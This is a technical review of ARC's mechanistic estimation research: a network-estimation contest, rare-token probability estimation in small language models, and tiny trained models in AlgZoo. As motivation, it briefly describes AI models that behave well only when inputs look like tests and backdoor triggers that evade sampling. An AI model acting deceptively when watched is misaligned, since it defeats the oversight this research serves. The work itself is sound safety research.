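| Method | Share of budget | Raw error | Adjusted error | Raw error of plain sampling at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation (Pepper) | 0.8% | 591 | 59 | 780 |
| Pepper's learned estimator | 13% | 150 | 19.5 | 48 |
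| Cipo's compressed fourth order | 62% | 26.6 | 16.5 | 10 |
| Cubature (skye_nygaard) | 64% | 2.4 | 1.55 | 9.7 |

This kind of cubature probably can't be improved much further. The contestant kaileh57 published a computer-checked bound which implies that no other fixed list of this size, with any non-negative weights, could be more than 0.023% better on average over very wide random networks of this depth. *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling* gives almost the same limit, which rises to 6.3% if the weights can be negative. That paper's proof came from a language model, and nobody has independently verified it. The bounds apply only to rules fixed in advance, so an estimator that chooses or weights its inputs based on the specific network could still do much better.

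### Using analytic means to correct samples

Analytic estimates proved more useful as corrections to sampling than as answers in themselves. The standard technique is a control variate. Suppose Y is the output we want to average, and C is another quantity from the same runs whose true mean we already know. If the sampled inputs happen to make C too high, they have probably pushed Y off as well, and we can correct for this:

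estimate = average(Y) − β · (average(C) − E[C]).

With the best choice of β, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between Y and C. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by a factor of about five.

In a deep network, C can be the value of a neuron in an earlier layer, and cumulant propagation can compute its mean. The best layer to use depends on a tradeoff, because neurons closer to the output correlate more strongly with it but have less accurate computed means, which add error to the corrected estimate. In the first layer, the means are exact but the correlation is weak.

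The measurements in *A technique census of Phase 1* follow this pattern. Using the first layer made the result about 7% worse, while using layer 6 improved it by a factor of 2.4. With perfectly known means, using the second-to-last layer would have improved it by a factor of 110. Accurate means for the deeper layers would therefore greatly improve even estimates based on sampling.

Cubature leaves less for a control variate to correct. It already averages polynomials of the inputs up to degree five exactly, so these polynomials are useless as controls, as kaileh57 proved. Corrections from the middle of the network can still help. Team Puffi combined cubature with an analytic estimate at layer 9 and reduced the raw error by 17.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 26%. Its adjusted error of 0.91 × 10⁻⁷ was among the lowest of the entries with write-ups.

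Replacing sampling with an analytic calculation at the end of the network worked less well. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes an estimator that samples through the first 31 layers and computes the last one analytically. An entry with this design had an adjusted error of 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, worse than good samplers achieved without the analytic step.

### Whether cubature counts as mechanistic

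Cubature is deterministic, but it is not mechanistic by ARC's working rule, because it assumes that the network behaves on untested directions as it does on tested ones. The list of directions does not depend on the weights, so someone who can run the network and knows that it is homogeneous could apply the method without seeing the weights.

Cubature arguably has a better reason to generalise than most sampling does, because it starts from a calculation that uses the network's structure. For random weights, one can calculate the correlation between the outputs in two directions from the angle between those directions. From these correlations, kaileh57 worked out in advance how well 66,048 outputs determine the average, which gave him his bound.

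That structure comes from the weights being random, and training can destroy it. If training left a backdoor that fires in one direction in a billion, the 66,048 fixed directions would almost certainly miss it, just as the same number of random ones would. Cubature therefore has the same weakness as sampling for the purpose that motivates ARC's research, and it seems fair to group it with sampling in this comparison.

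The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not ruled on cubature specifically. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), for a separate $10,000 Phase 1 prize, ARC says it is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and careful performance optimisation. It makes an exception for clever sampling methods that rely on interesting observations about structure, which could include cubature.

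### How far to trust the leaderboard

The published entries may not include the best methods. One contestant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. The prizes for the best scores gave contestants a reason not to share their methods.

For a while, two entries led the public leaderboard with adjusted errors of 0.001 and 0.015 × 10⁻⁷, far lower than any known method could explain. Both disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the entries at the end of Phase 1. jamesrahenry found no public explanation. Another contestant, mliston, disclosed that one of his high-ranking entries had benefited from a bug that made the counter miss about half of its FLOPs.

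After the rescoring, an entry by ednacob led with a raw error of 0.36 × 10⁻⁷ and an adjusted error of 0.18 × 10⁻⁷. Its raw error is about a fifth that of good cubature entries, but ednacob has not published the method. According to jamesrahenry's speculation, it runs the network on the usual directions but weights them differently for each network.

Some indirect evidence makes this plausible. The contestant andrei_bulzan used the true answers to choose weights for the 129 sets of directions, and these weights reduced the error on held-out neurons by a factor of about 5.5. No contestant has published a way to find such weights without the answers. If ednacob has found one, the best method in Phase 1 would still run the network many times, but much of its advantage would come from using information about the particular network.

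Write-ups also contain conflicting claims that someone could check. Team Puffi reports that adding the last of the 129 sets of directions reduces the error by 19%, while ely2sh measured a reduction of about 1%.

The public scores also come from only 50 networks, which contestants could test against repeatedly. *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score*, a write-up of another cubature entry, warns that the entry's public score does not establish how well it would do on new networks. AIcrowd planned from the start to base the prizes on a fresh set of networks, but it does not appear to have published Phase 1 results on those networks by early October 2026. Its announcement of Phase 2 says the re-evaluations are in progress, and a contestant has cited 15 November as the date for naming the winners.

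### Phase 2

For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget of 2⁴¹ FLOPs is still enough for about 65,000 runs, but the ratio of depth to width is one eighth of what it was in Phase 1, so the conjectured error bound is much lower.

Early evidence suggests that the change is large enough to reverse the outcome. 504aldo reports that his estimator was about 200 times better than plain sampling on networks of this size. In Phase 1, cubature was about four times better than plain sampling.

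A win for cumulant propagation in Phase 2 would strengthen the case that it beats sampling on wide networks, but it would not answer the harder question from Phase 1, because the organisers have moved the test back towards conditions where the method already worked. AIcrowd still expects dependence on depth to be a challenge at 16 layers.

At the July town hall, ARC said that cumulant propagation would probably beat quasi-Monte Carlo on the deeper networks in the long run, and that it planned to build a strong quasi-Monte Carlo baseline to test this. Phase 2 has $100,000 in prizes and accepts entries until 17 October 2026, with another week for write-ups.

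## Estimating rare outputs

Monte Carlo sampling is weakest when the output of interest is rare. Suppose an output has probability p, and we estimate p as the share of N random runs that produce it. The variance of a single run is about p, so the mean squared error is about p/N. If we always guess zero instead, the squared error is p². Guessing zero is therefore more accurate whenever p is below 1/N.

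For example, if an output has a probability of one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 runs never produce it, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the true value. Estimating a probability p to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p runs, which is a hundred million here.

### The catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate such probabilities as part of a training scheme. A program called a catastrophe detector would read a model's output and return 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers would search for an input distribution that maximizes the detector's average, while adjusting the model to minimize it. Both steps require an estimate of this average, which is the probability of a catastrophe. If the estimate comes from samples that contain no catastrophes, it is zero, and training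 cannot reduce it further. Whether anyone could build a reliable detector is a separate problem.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post announcing its first empirical paper, gives several reasons to care about events this rare. People may run a model on far more inputs after its release than its developers did in training. Attackers may also look for inputs that cause failures. The hardest case is a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test. Developers could try to catch such a model by choosing a distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input the model might later receive, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophe over that distribution.

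In the earlier example of an alarm with three independent one-in-a-million conditions, knowing the structure let us use about three million runs instead of about 10¹⁸. Three million runs give only a rough answer, because each condition appears about once. To get within about 17%, each condition would have to appear about a hundred times, which takes 300 million runs in total. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs for the same accuracy.

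But this shortcut assumes the conditions are independent. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three. The true probability of an alarm is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Each condition's own probability would rise by only 0.1%, so measuring the conditions separately would not reveal the mistake.

### Rare tokens in small language models

The first test on trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, came from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which a machine-learning conference published in 2025. (This is Gabriel Wu, who wrote the thesis on deduction-projection estimators.)

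A language model reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. In this study, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often it outputs a particular token when the input is random.

Wu and Hilton used three small models with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They drew inputs from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words in random order and fragments of Python code. They sampled the token at each position independently.

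To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, which is too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed by sampling more often from inputs likely to produce the target, then reweighting the results. Suppose a model outputs the target only when five positions in the input each hold a particular word, and each does so independently with probability 1/10. The probability of the output is then 10⁻⁵. If we draw each of those words with probability 1/2 instead, the output appears in one of every 32 runs on average. We multiply each appearance by (0.1/0.5)⁵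 = 0.00032, because these inputs are that much less likely under the original distribution. The expected average is still 0.00032/32 = 10⁻⁵, but a thousand runs are enough to estimate it to within about 18%, whereas plain sampling would need about three million.

The difficulty is knowing which words to favour. Wu and Hilton tried two methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's logit, and draws the helpful tokens more often. It chooses the token at each position independently, so it can miss combinations, such as an output that appears only when the last two tokens match.
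- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring whole inputs that give the target a high logit. It can therefore find combinations. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training.

### Activation extrapolation

Both forms of importance sampling have to find at least one input that produces the target. Activation extrapolation avoids this by recording the model's activations on ordinary random inputs and estimating how often the activations would reach the values that produce the target.

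The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the 512 activations just before the matrix that turns them into logits. It splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, where a lies along one chosen direction and b is the rest. It assumes a and b are independent and combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 real lists into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. QLD sorts the values of a so that it can compute this share without checking every pair.

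How much this helps depends on how much a and b each contribute to the output. Wu and Hilton worked out a simple case in which a and b are independent Gaussians. If they contribute equally, QLD needs about p^(−1/2) runs, or 32,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁹. If one contributes twice as much, it needs about p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only one contributes, QLD is no better than plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton also tested a simple baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit and calculates the probability from the Gaussian's tail.

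None of these methods is mechanistic by ARC's working rule. QLD comes closest because it assumes independence, but it still uses random runs to estimate how the activations are distributed.

### Importance sampling wins

If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This is the Itakura–Saito loss. It is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing the constants a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other target tokens. The best constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every token.

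The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

One or the other of the two importance sampling methods had the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. The exception was Spanish text on the one-layer model, where QLD had the lowest loss. MHIS did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them. But even its estimates were rough. A loss of 1.48 would result if every estimate were about 11 times too high, or 3.8 times too low.

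The two methods did not use quite the same amount of compute. Importance sampling also had to calculate gradients, and it had to start again for each target token, while QLD reused the same 65,536 runs for all of them. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it improved for a while but levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They concluded that the main problem was the presumption of independence, since extra runs would have removed the error from an unequal split between a and b.

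This is evidence against ARC's bet, because ARC expects mechanistic estimators to match even clever sampling methods. ARC acknowledges that more advanced methods than the winning ones might have done better still, and says it did not implement them because it was more excited about activation extrapolation. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of the estimators tested was fully mechanistic.

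### Why ARC still wants an alternative

Wu and Hilton give a theoretical example in which importance sampling fails. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. If a model outputs the SHA-256 of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. But if we treat the 256 bits as random, we can immediately estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling would fail for the same reason on a model that misbehaved only when the SHA-256 of its input had a particular value.

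They also want to use the estimates in training. Reducing an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding inputs that cause the bad output and training the model on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. Reducing an estimate based on activations could make a bad output less likely before anyone has found an input that causes it.

These are good reasons to look for another method, but they don't show that one exists for trained models. The hash example is also unusually easy to analyse, because cryptographers designed SHA-256's outputs to look random.

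### Later work on language models

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) challenged the 2024 ranking. They pointed out that fitting a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the fitting, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. They therefore scored the methods on the same models and input distributions with a new loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero.

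They also introduced a new estimator that searches through activations instead of inputs. It starts with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. In each round, it discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If half survive each time, 30 rounds are enough to reach a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

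With a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator beat QLD and both importance sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, QLD beat the new estimator because QLD tends to overestimate. The 2024 result that importance sampling beats activation extrapolation therefore depends partly on the choice of loss.

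The true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. If a token has probability 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce it only about four times, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%. The new estimator may also count activations that no real input can produce. And because it generalises from sampled activations, even a clear win would not count in favour of mechanistic estimation.

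Two other papers estimate rare events in complete answers instead of single tokens, and use the model's internals to guide sampling rather than replace it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. The method adjusts the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to match the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) samples only from the original model, but periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem, based on the model's internal representations, more likely to end in the rare event. It reports better estimates than plain sampling on both small and modern large models.

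### Rare outputs of random networks

A mechanistic estimator has beaten plain sampling by a wide margin on random networks. In networks with width 256 and 4 hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that returns 1 if its input z is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output of a neuron is then the probability that z exceeds 3.

The probability of exceeding the same threshold varies greatly between neurons. In a typical network of this kind, z has a standard deviation of about 0.9 over the inputs. If its average is 0, the threshold is 3.4 standard deviations above the average, and z exceeds it about 4 times in 10,000. If its average is −1, the threshold is 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and z exceeds it about 3 times in a million.

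Wu and colleagues used the factorised version of cumulant propagation with K = 3, which took about as many FLOPs as 5,695 runs of the network. They tested 205 random seeds and sorted the results into seven groups by probability, each covering a factor of ten. They calculated each group's relative error by dividing its typical error by its typical probability.

With 5,695 runs, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs to do as well, or 1,100 times the compute. Cumulant propagation beat all the baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At small enough probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

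Two of the baselines extrapolate from samples. One uses the 5,695 runs to estimate the mean and variance of z, then calculates the probability as if z were Gaussian, much like GLD. The other also estimates the third cumulant of z and includes it through the same Hermite expansion that cumulant propagation uses. Below 1/N, the order from best to worst was:

1. cumulant propagation
2. sampling with the third cumulant
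3. sampling with a Gaussian
4. guessing zero
5. plain sampling

The third cumulant matters because small departures from a Gaussian have large effects far out in the tail. Dividing it by the cube of the standard deviation gives the skewness, which does not depend on the scale of z. At 4.5 standard deviations, a skewness of just 0.05 raises the calculated probability by about 75%. Estimating the skewness from 5,695 samples typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is enough to change the probability by about half. Cumulant propagation avoids this sampling noise because it calculates the skewness from the weights.

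However, Wu and colleagues did not test importance sampling, which did best on language models. It could do well here too, since one could shift the Gaussian inputs in a direction that tends to increase z. The experiment therefore shows that cumulant propagation beats plain sampling and simple extrapolation at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but not that it beats the best sampling methods.

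### Rare outputs that come from a separate mechanism

The problem may also be easier in random networks than in trained ones. Each z is close to Gaussian and usually becomes extreme because many of its 256 contributions are somewhat high at once. A few low-order cumulants describe this well.

In a trained network, a rare output may instead come from a mechanism that stays off for nearly all inputs. Suppose z is a standard normal variable, except that one input in a million contains a trigger that adds 10 to z. The trigger changes the mean by 0.00001, the variance by 0.0001 and the third cumulant by 0.001. An estimator that uses the exact values of all three would estimate the probability that z exceeds 6 as about 10⁻⁹. The true probability is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times higher. The trigger has a large effect only on much higher cumulants, adding about 1 to the sixth and 10,000 to the tenth.

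There is some evidence that Gaussian approximations work less well in trained models. GLD was barely better than a constant guess on the small transformers, while the similar Gaussian baseline clearly beat guessing zero on random networks. When Parulekar and Liu tuned their estimator, modelling the activations as Gaussian gave a median loss about five times higher than using a heavier-tailed distribution.

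A heavier-tailed distribution might not solve the trigger problem, because ordinary inputs contain almost no information about the trigger. An estimator that received the trigger as advice could calculate the probability separately for inputs with and without it, weight each result by how common those inputs are, and add the two. Cumulant propagation in its current form cannot use such advice.

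## Small trained networks

Cumulant propagation relies on each neuron adding up many weakly related values. Training can make those values strongly related, and a hidden trigger is an extreme case of this. An estimator that keeps only low-order cumulants may then miss what the network has learned.

In the two-neuron example, covariance propagation estimated the average of ReLU(h₁ − h₂) as 0.227, when the true value was 0.178. Adding up 100 independent copies of h₁ − h₂ and rescaling removed nearly all of the error. But if training made all 100 copies respond to the same feature of the input, so that they were identical, their average would be exactly h₁ − h₂ and the estimate would still be 0.227, even with a million copies. Each of the 100 identical copies has a weight of 1/100, compared with 1/10 in the independent case, so no single weight looks unusual.

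### Covariances in trained networks

Training does not always do this much damage. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) derives conditions under which the Gaussian approximation still holds after training in a wide network. Roughly, individual weights must stay small, and different neurons in a layer must receive nearly uncorrelated inputs, a condition that identical copies violate.

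One test of the approximation used a version of the XOR problem with two inputs and four Gaussian clusters, one in each quadrant, where clusters in opposite quadrants belong to the same class. For each network, the mean and covariance of each cluster were carried through the layers separately, and the sum of the four predicted output distributions was compared with the network's actual outputs. Across 50 trained networks, which classified 97.0% of inputs correctly (the best possible is 97.5%), the predictions were less accurate than for random networks and got slightly worse with depth, but the differences were still small.

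Following the four clusters separately matters because their combined distribution is far from Gaussian. In effect, the estimator is given the cluster structure and uses it to split the problem into parts that low-order cumulants can describe.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Fischer and colleagues found that means and covariances captured most of what the internal layers did, while the first layer also extracted higher-order statistics from the images. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center would let an estimator learn the images' statistics from examples, because nothing has optimised the data to fool us.

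*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) derives exact formulas for the covariance of two neurons' outputs, given Gaussian inputs, for the ReLU, GELU and several other activation functions. Kuang and Lin tested the GELU version on Bayesian networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. These networks had one hidden layer and were trained on eleven public regression datasets. The exact formulas brought the predicted output distribution about ten times closer to a Monte Carlo reference, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, than the truncated series of Wright and colleagues did.

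In a wide random network, the exact formulas would barely change the error, because the first term of the series is already nearly enough. The formulas help more when neurons are strongly correlated. But neither Fischer and colleagues nor Kuang and Lin compared their method's squared error with that of sampling at equal compute, so their results do not test the matching sampling principle. Kuang and Lin's formulas also do not cover softmax, so they do not apply to the attention layers of transformers.

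Even with exact covariances, the Gaussian approximation fails when a neuron's values are far from Gaussian. In Kuang and Lin's own counterexample, a neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron fires if this value exceeds 3, which never happens. The first neuron has mean 1 and variance 1. A Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so covariance propagation predicts that the next neuron will sometimes fire.

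### A zoo of tiny models

ARC's *AlgZoo* provides the most direct test of how well mechanistic estimators handle learned structure. It is a collection of small transformers and recurrent neural networks (RNNs, which read a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at every step) that ARC trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent by far the longest on RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

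Such a model keeps a list h of d hidden neurons, all starting at zero. For each number x in the sequence, it updates them by

h ← ReLU(A·h + b·x),

where A is a d-by-d matrix and b is a list of d weights. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the model answers with the highest-scoring position. For a sequence of n numbers, the model has d² + d + nd parameters.

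The quantity to estimate is the model's accuracy on independent standard normal inputs. ARC trained the models on a closely related loss rather than on accuracy. For a list of ten numbers, a very crude mechanistic estimate is 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. If the model is right 95.3% of the time, this estimate has a squared error of 0.73, 16 times the MSE of running the model on a single random input.

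### Ten parameters, worked in full

ARC's smallest worked example is a network with two hidden neurons that takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. The second largest of two numbers is the smaller one.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand that is easier to follow than the trained model. After it reads x₀, its hidden neurons are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After it reads x₁, they are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀. The second position's score is the second neuron minus the first, which equals x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

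The trained model does nearly the same thing with slightly different coefficients. Suppose that x₀ is positive. After some rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged, the two hidden neurons end up holding

ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁),

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. It equals B times the second neuron minus A times the first, where A and B are now positive numbers that depend on the output weights.

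If x₁ is below p·x₀, only the second neuron is active, so Δ is positive and the model correctly picks the second position. If x₁ is above r·x₀, only the first neuron is active, and the model correctly picks the first position. Mistakes are possible only in between, where both neurons are active and

Δ = (Ap + Br)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁.

The model would be perfect if Ap + Br equalled A + B. In the trained model, the two sums differ by about one part in 2,048, so the model switches its answer at the line x₁ = (1 + δ)·x₀, where |δ| is about 1/2,048, instead of at x₁ = x₀.

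The angle between these two lines is about δ/2. There is a similar wedge where x₀ is negative, so the wrong answers fill a total angle of about δ. All directions are equally likely for standard normal inputs, which makes the error rate

δ/(2π) ≈ 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the measured error rate. Simply assuming 100% accuracy gives a squared error of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which sampling would need 13,000 runs to match. An estimate that uses the actual coefficients is exact up to rounding and takes about as much arithmetic as a few runs. Sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to estimate the error rate to within 10%.

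### Surprise accounting

An accurate estimate can still leave much of the network unexplained. ARC therefore has a second test, called surprise accounting, which it generally considers harder to pass than matching sampling. It measures surprise in bits. Finding that something is true when it had a probability of 1/2 beforehand costs one bit, and a result with a probability of 1/2ᵏ costs k bits. The formula is

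total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts every unexpected result that the estimator had to look up in the weights. The second measures how unexpected the true accuracy is given the estimate. An explanation counts as a full understanding if the two terms add up to no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. For example, picking the best of 2⁴⁰ random settings is 40 bits of optimisation.

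For the ten-parameter model, the first term has three parts:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions where only one neuron is active.
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the two regions where both neurons are active, at 11 bits each.

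The second term is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. Nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation the training used, so this is a judgement.

Running the model on many inputs does badly by this standard. If we assume each answer is a coin flip, finding 1,000 correct answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves the remaining inputs unexplained.

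The method used on the ten-parameter model also fails for larger ones. It checks every region in which a fixed set of neurons is active, and the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. The weights of a 432-parameter model hold fewer than 14,000 bits at 32 bits each, so an explanation that uses one bit for each of 14,000 regions is too long. Checking so many regions would also take more compute than sampling.

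### Where the explanations run out

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Far better than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. An estimate for a single model could be right by luck, so ARC added random noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the noisy versions.

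The 432-parameter model contains some recognisable machinery. Two of its neurons, here called P and Q, approximately follow the rules

P ← ReLU(P + Q), Q ← ReLU(x − P − Q).

The sum of P and Q is the largest number so far. If the sequence starts 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, then P takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1.2, Q takes the values 0.5, 0.7 and 0, and their sum takes the values 0.5, 1.2 and 1.2.

Three more neurons build on these two. One compares the maximum so far with the latest number. The other two do the same but leave out one particular earlier number when taking the maximum. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. The new maximum is then the second largest number, so these quantities are useful for the task. ARC built a model by hand that computes the maximum without each of the ten numbers in turn. It has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate.

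But this accounts for only five of the trained model's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade model. The rules above are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors add up. The analysis therefore gives no good estimate of the model's accuracy and does not yet meet ARC's standard for an explanation.

ARC has issued a public challenge to match sampling on the 432-parameter model at equal compute. It says it would consider success on this model, or on most of the larger models in the collection, a major research breakthrough.

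Mikewins, an ARC researcher, sounded more optimistic in a forum comment, guessing that estimation would be little harder for simple trained networks like these than for random ones, and possibly easier. He expects that finding one algorithm that works for every trained network would be strictly harder, because it would also have to cover untrained networks as a limiting case. The 32-parameter result gives little support to his first guess, since the advantage over sampling had already disappeared at that size. However, people found the existing explanations by inspecting the weights, and an algorithm might find better ones.

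### A trained second layer

AlgZoo starts from complete trained models. The Alignment Research Center has also tried to add training to a problem it could already solve. It takes a network with one very wide hidden layer, leaves the first layer of weights random, and trains only the second, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), to match a target function. The second layer computes a weighted sum, f(x), which then goes through a final activation function to give the output. The task is to estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs, for any second-layer weights, with the error averaged over the random first layer.

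ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants of f may not be those of low order. Suppose there are 256 inputs. If the trained second layer makes f respond to a single input, f might be x₁² − 1. If it instead spreads its response evenly over all the inputs, f might be the sum of x_i² − 1 divided by 16. Both have mean 0 and variance 2. The table gives their higher cumulants, each divided by the matching power of the standard deviation:

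| Order | One input | Spread over 256 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 68 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 480 | 0.007 |

In the second case, we can safely stop after a few orders. In the first, each cumulant is larger than the one before.

ARC's solution gives the estimator a different summary of f as advice. Because f is close to a polynomial in the inputs, one can write it in terms of Hermite polynomials. With n₀ inputs, the coefficients of degree d fit in a table with n₀ᵈ entries. The advice can be about as long as the list of second-layer weights, which has one entry per hidden neuron. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, it can hold tables up to degree 3. ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn these tables alongside SGD. This is plausible because, for a fixed first layer, f is linear in the second-layer weights, so every update to those weights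 changes the tables proportionally.

The estimator then has to turn the tables into the cumulants of f, and this was the step ARC had not solved in 2025. When f has only terms of degree 2, the calculation is easy. If A is the matrix of coefficients, the second, third and fourth cumulants are

2·tr(A²), 8·tr(A³) and 48·tr(A⁴),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The third cumulant multiplies three copies of A in a ring, summing over the shared indices. Tables of higher degree can connect in many more ways, and the full answer is an infinite sum over all of them.

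If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise, it needs a way to skip combinations that contribute almost nothing. ARC proposed computing each combination piece by piece and abandoning it once an intermediate result is small enough, because a large contribution requires every piece to be large. Mikewins later added that many of the series ARC uses do not strictly converge, which becomes a problem at high accuracy.

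ARC has not announced a complete solution. Even a complete solution would cover only networks in which just the second layer is trained, and the method would still have to be extended to deeper networks and to hidden layers about as wide as the input. ARC also thinks the algorithm could be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity.

### Training on the estimate

A mechanistic estimate of a network's loss can also be used to train the network, because one can calculate how the estimate changes with each weight. Mechanistic training applies gradient descent to this estimate instead of the average loss on a batch of samples. Its main appeal is that it could teach a network to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in the training data. The Alignment Research Center expects the resulting models to generalise differently from ordinary ones, perhaps performing somewhat worse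 elsewhere in order to avoid such events.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea by training a small student network to imitate a larger teacher network with random weights, a method they call mechanistic distillation. The teacher had width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers.

The loss was the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues treated the two networks as one, with no connections between the halves and the same input to both. Covariance propagation then gives the means, variances and covariances of all the outputs. For a teacher output A and the matching student output B, the loss is

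E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

Each step of the mechanistic method used about as many FLOPs as a step of SGD on 36 samples. Wu and colleagues ran both methods for 256 steps and tuned the step size of each. Both students learned something about how the teacher's outputs depend on the input, but the mechanistic method was slightly less efficient than SGD.

One possible reason is that the student stops being random as it trains. Another is that the errors of covariance propagation do not cancel. Suppose sampling makes an error of 1 in a random direction at each step, while covariance propagation makes an error of only 0.1, but always in the same direction. After 256 steps, the random errors add up to about √256 = 16, and the consistent ones to 25.6.

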